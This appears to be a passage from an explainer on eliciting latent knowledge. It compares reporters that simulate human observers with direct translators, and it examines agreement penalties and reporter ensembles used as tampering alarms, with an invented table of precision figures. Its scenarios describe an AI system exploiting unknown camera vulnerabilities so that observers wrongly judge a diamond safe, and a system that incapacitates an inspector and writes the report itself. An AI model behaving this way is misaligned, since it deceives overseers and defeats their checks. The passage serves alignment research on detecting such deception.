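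Suppose the camera has 100 software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and uses number 9. An observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that any of them was used, and concludes that the diamond is safe. One label from a case like this is enough to reject a reporter that simulates the observer.

It does not, however, rule out a reporter that simulates a more careful observer, one who checks all 100 vulnerabilities. That reporter can match the direct translator on everything the operator does. But it fails when the AI system exploits some fact about transistors that no person knows. The operator can't label that case, because nobody could plan the attack without knowing that fact. Better-informed labellers help, but the student may then learn to imitate a judge slightly better than the best of them, and that judge can still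 be fooled.

An agreement penalty would help a little with this choice. If the anchor is the ordinary observer, only the direct translator disagrees with it about the transistor attacks, so the direct translator has a lower penalty than the careful simulator. But a careful simulator with an added exception could have a lower penalty than either.

Trusted labels therefore work well when people could understand a system's tampering by investigating thoroughly, because a careful simulator is then as useful as a direct translator. If people could not understand the tampering even then, the labels cannot be used to identify the right member of the ensemble, even if it contains one.

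### Choosing an answer and raising an alarm

So far the developer has needed one ensemble member whose answers are right. Daniels and colleagues also mention using a diverse ensemble to estimate how uncertain a prediction is. In the vault, a developer could treat disagreement among the members as a reason to look more closely at a plan.

In an appendix on what they would do in practice, Christiano and colleagues recommend training many different reporters and treating a plan as problematic if any one of them reports tampering. They reason that a reporter that does well in training but fails later has most likely become something like a human simulator, which would fail by reporting that all is well. A single report of tampering therefore deserves attention even if every other reporter disagrees.

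They add that the argument no longer holds if developers train any reporter to say scary things or "to be diverse for diversity's sake". An agreement penalty does both when the supervisor labels every plan safe, because the only way to disagree is to answer "stolen". A report of theft may then reflect the penalty rather than the predictor's latent knowledge.

The damage grows with the size of the ensemble. If each reporter raises false alarms on its own random 10% of harmless plans, ten reporters together flag 65% of them, and 50 reporters flag 99.5%. Christiano and colleagues would vary the reporters' training data, architectures and regularisation, which does not directly reward a reporter for raising an alarm.

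Still, an alarm can be useful at a much lower precision than an answer would need. The table uses invented numbers for the 1,000 plans, 20 of which hide a theft.

| Reporter | "Stolen" answers | Real thefts among them | Accuracy of its answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 0 | 0 | 98% |
| Direct translator | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| Partly informed, trained to disagree | 100 | 15 | 91% |
| Disagrees at random | 100 | 2 | 88.4% |

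A developer who used the third reporter's answers would do worse than one who trusted the human simulator, because the third reporter's precision of disagreement is only 15%. Used as an alarm, it flags a tenth of the plans and catches three quarters of the thefts. Inspecting a flagged plan is worthwhile if the precision exceeds the cost of an inspection divided by the loss it would prevent. If a theft costs 20 times as much as an inspection, the threshold is 5%, and only the third reporter, not the random one, exceeds it.

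But inspections only help if they can uncover the truth. Christiano and colleagues worry about a system that incapacitates the person sent to check the vault and writes the inspection report itself. A developer who cannot trust inspections can still refuse every flagged plan, but with the third reporter that means giving up 85 harmless plans to stop 15 thefts, and five thefts would still get through.
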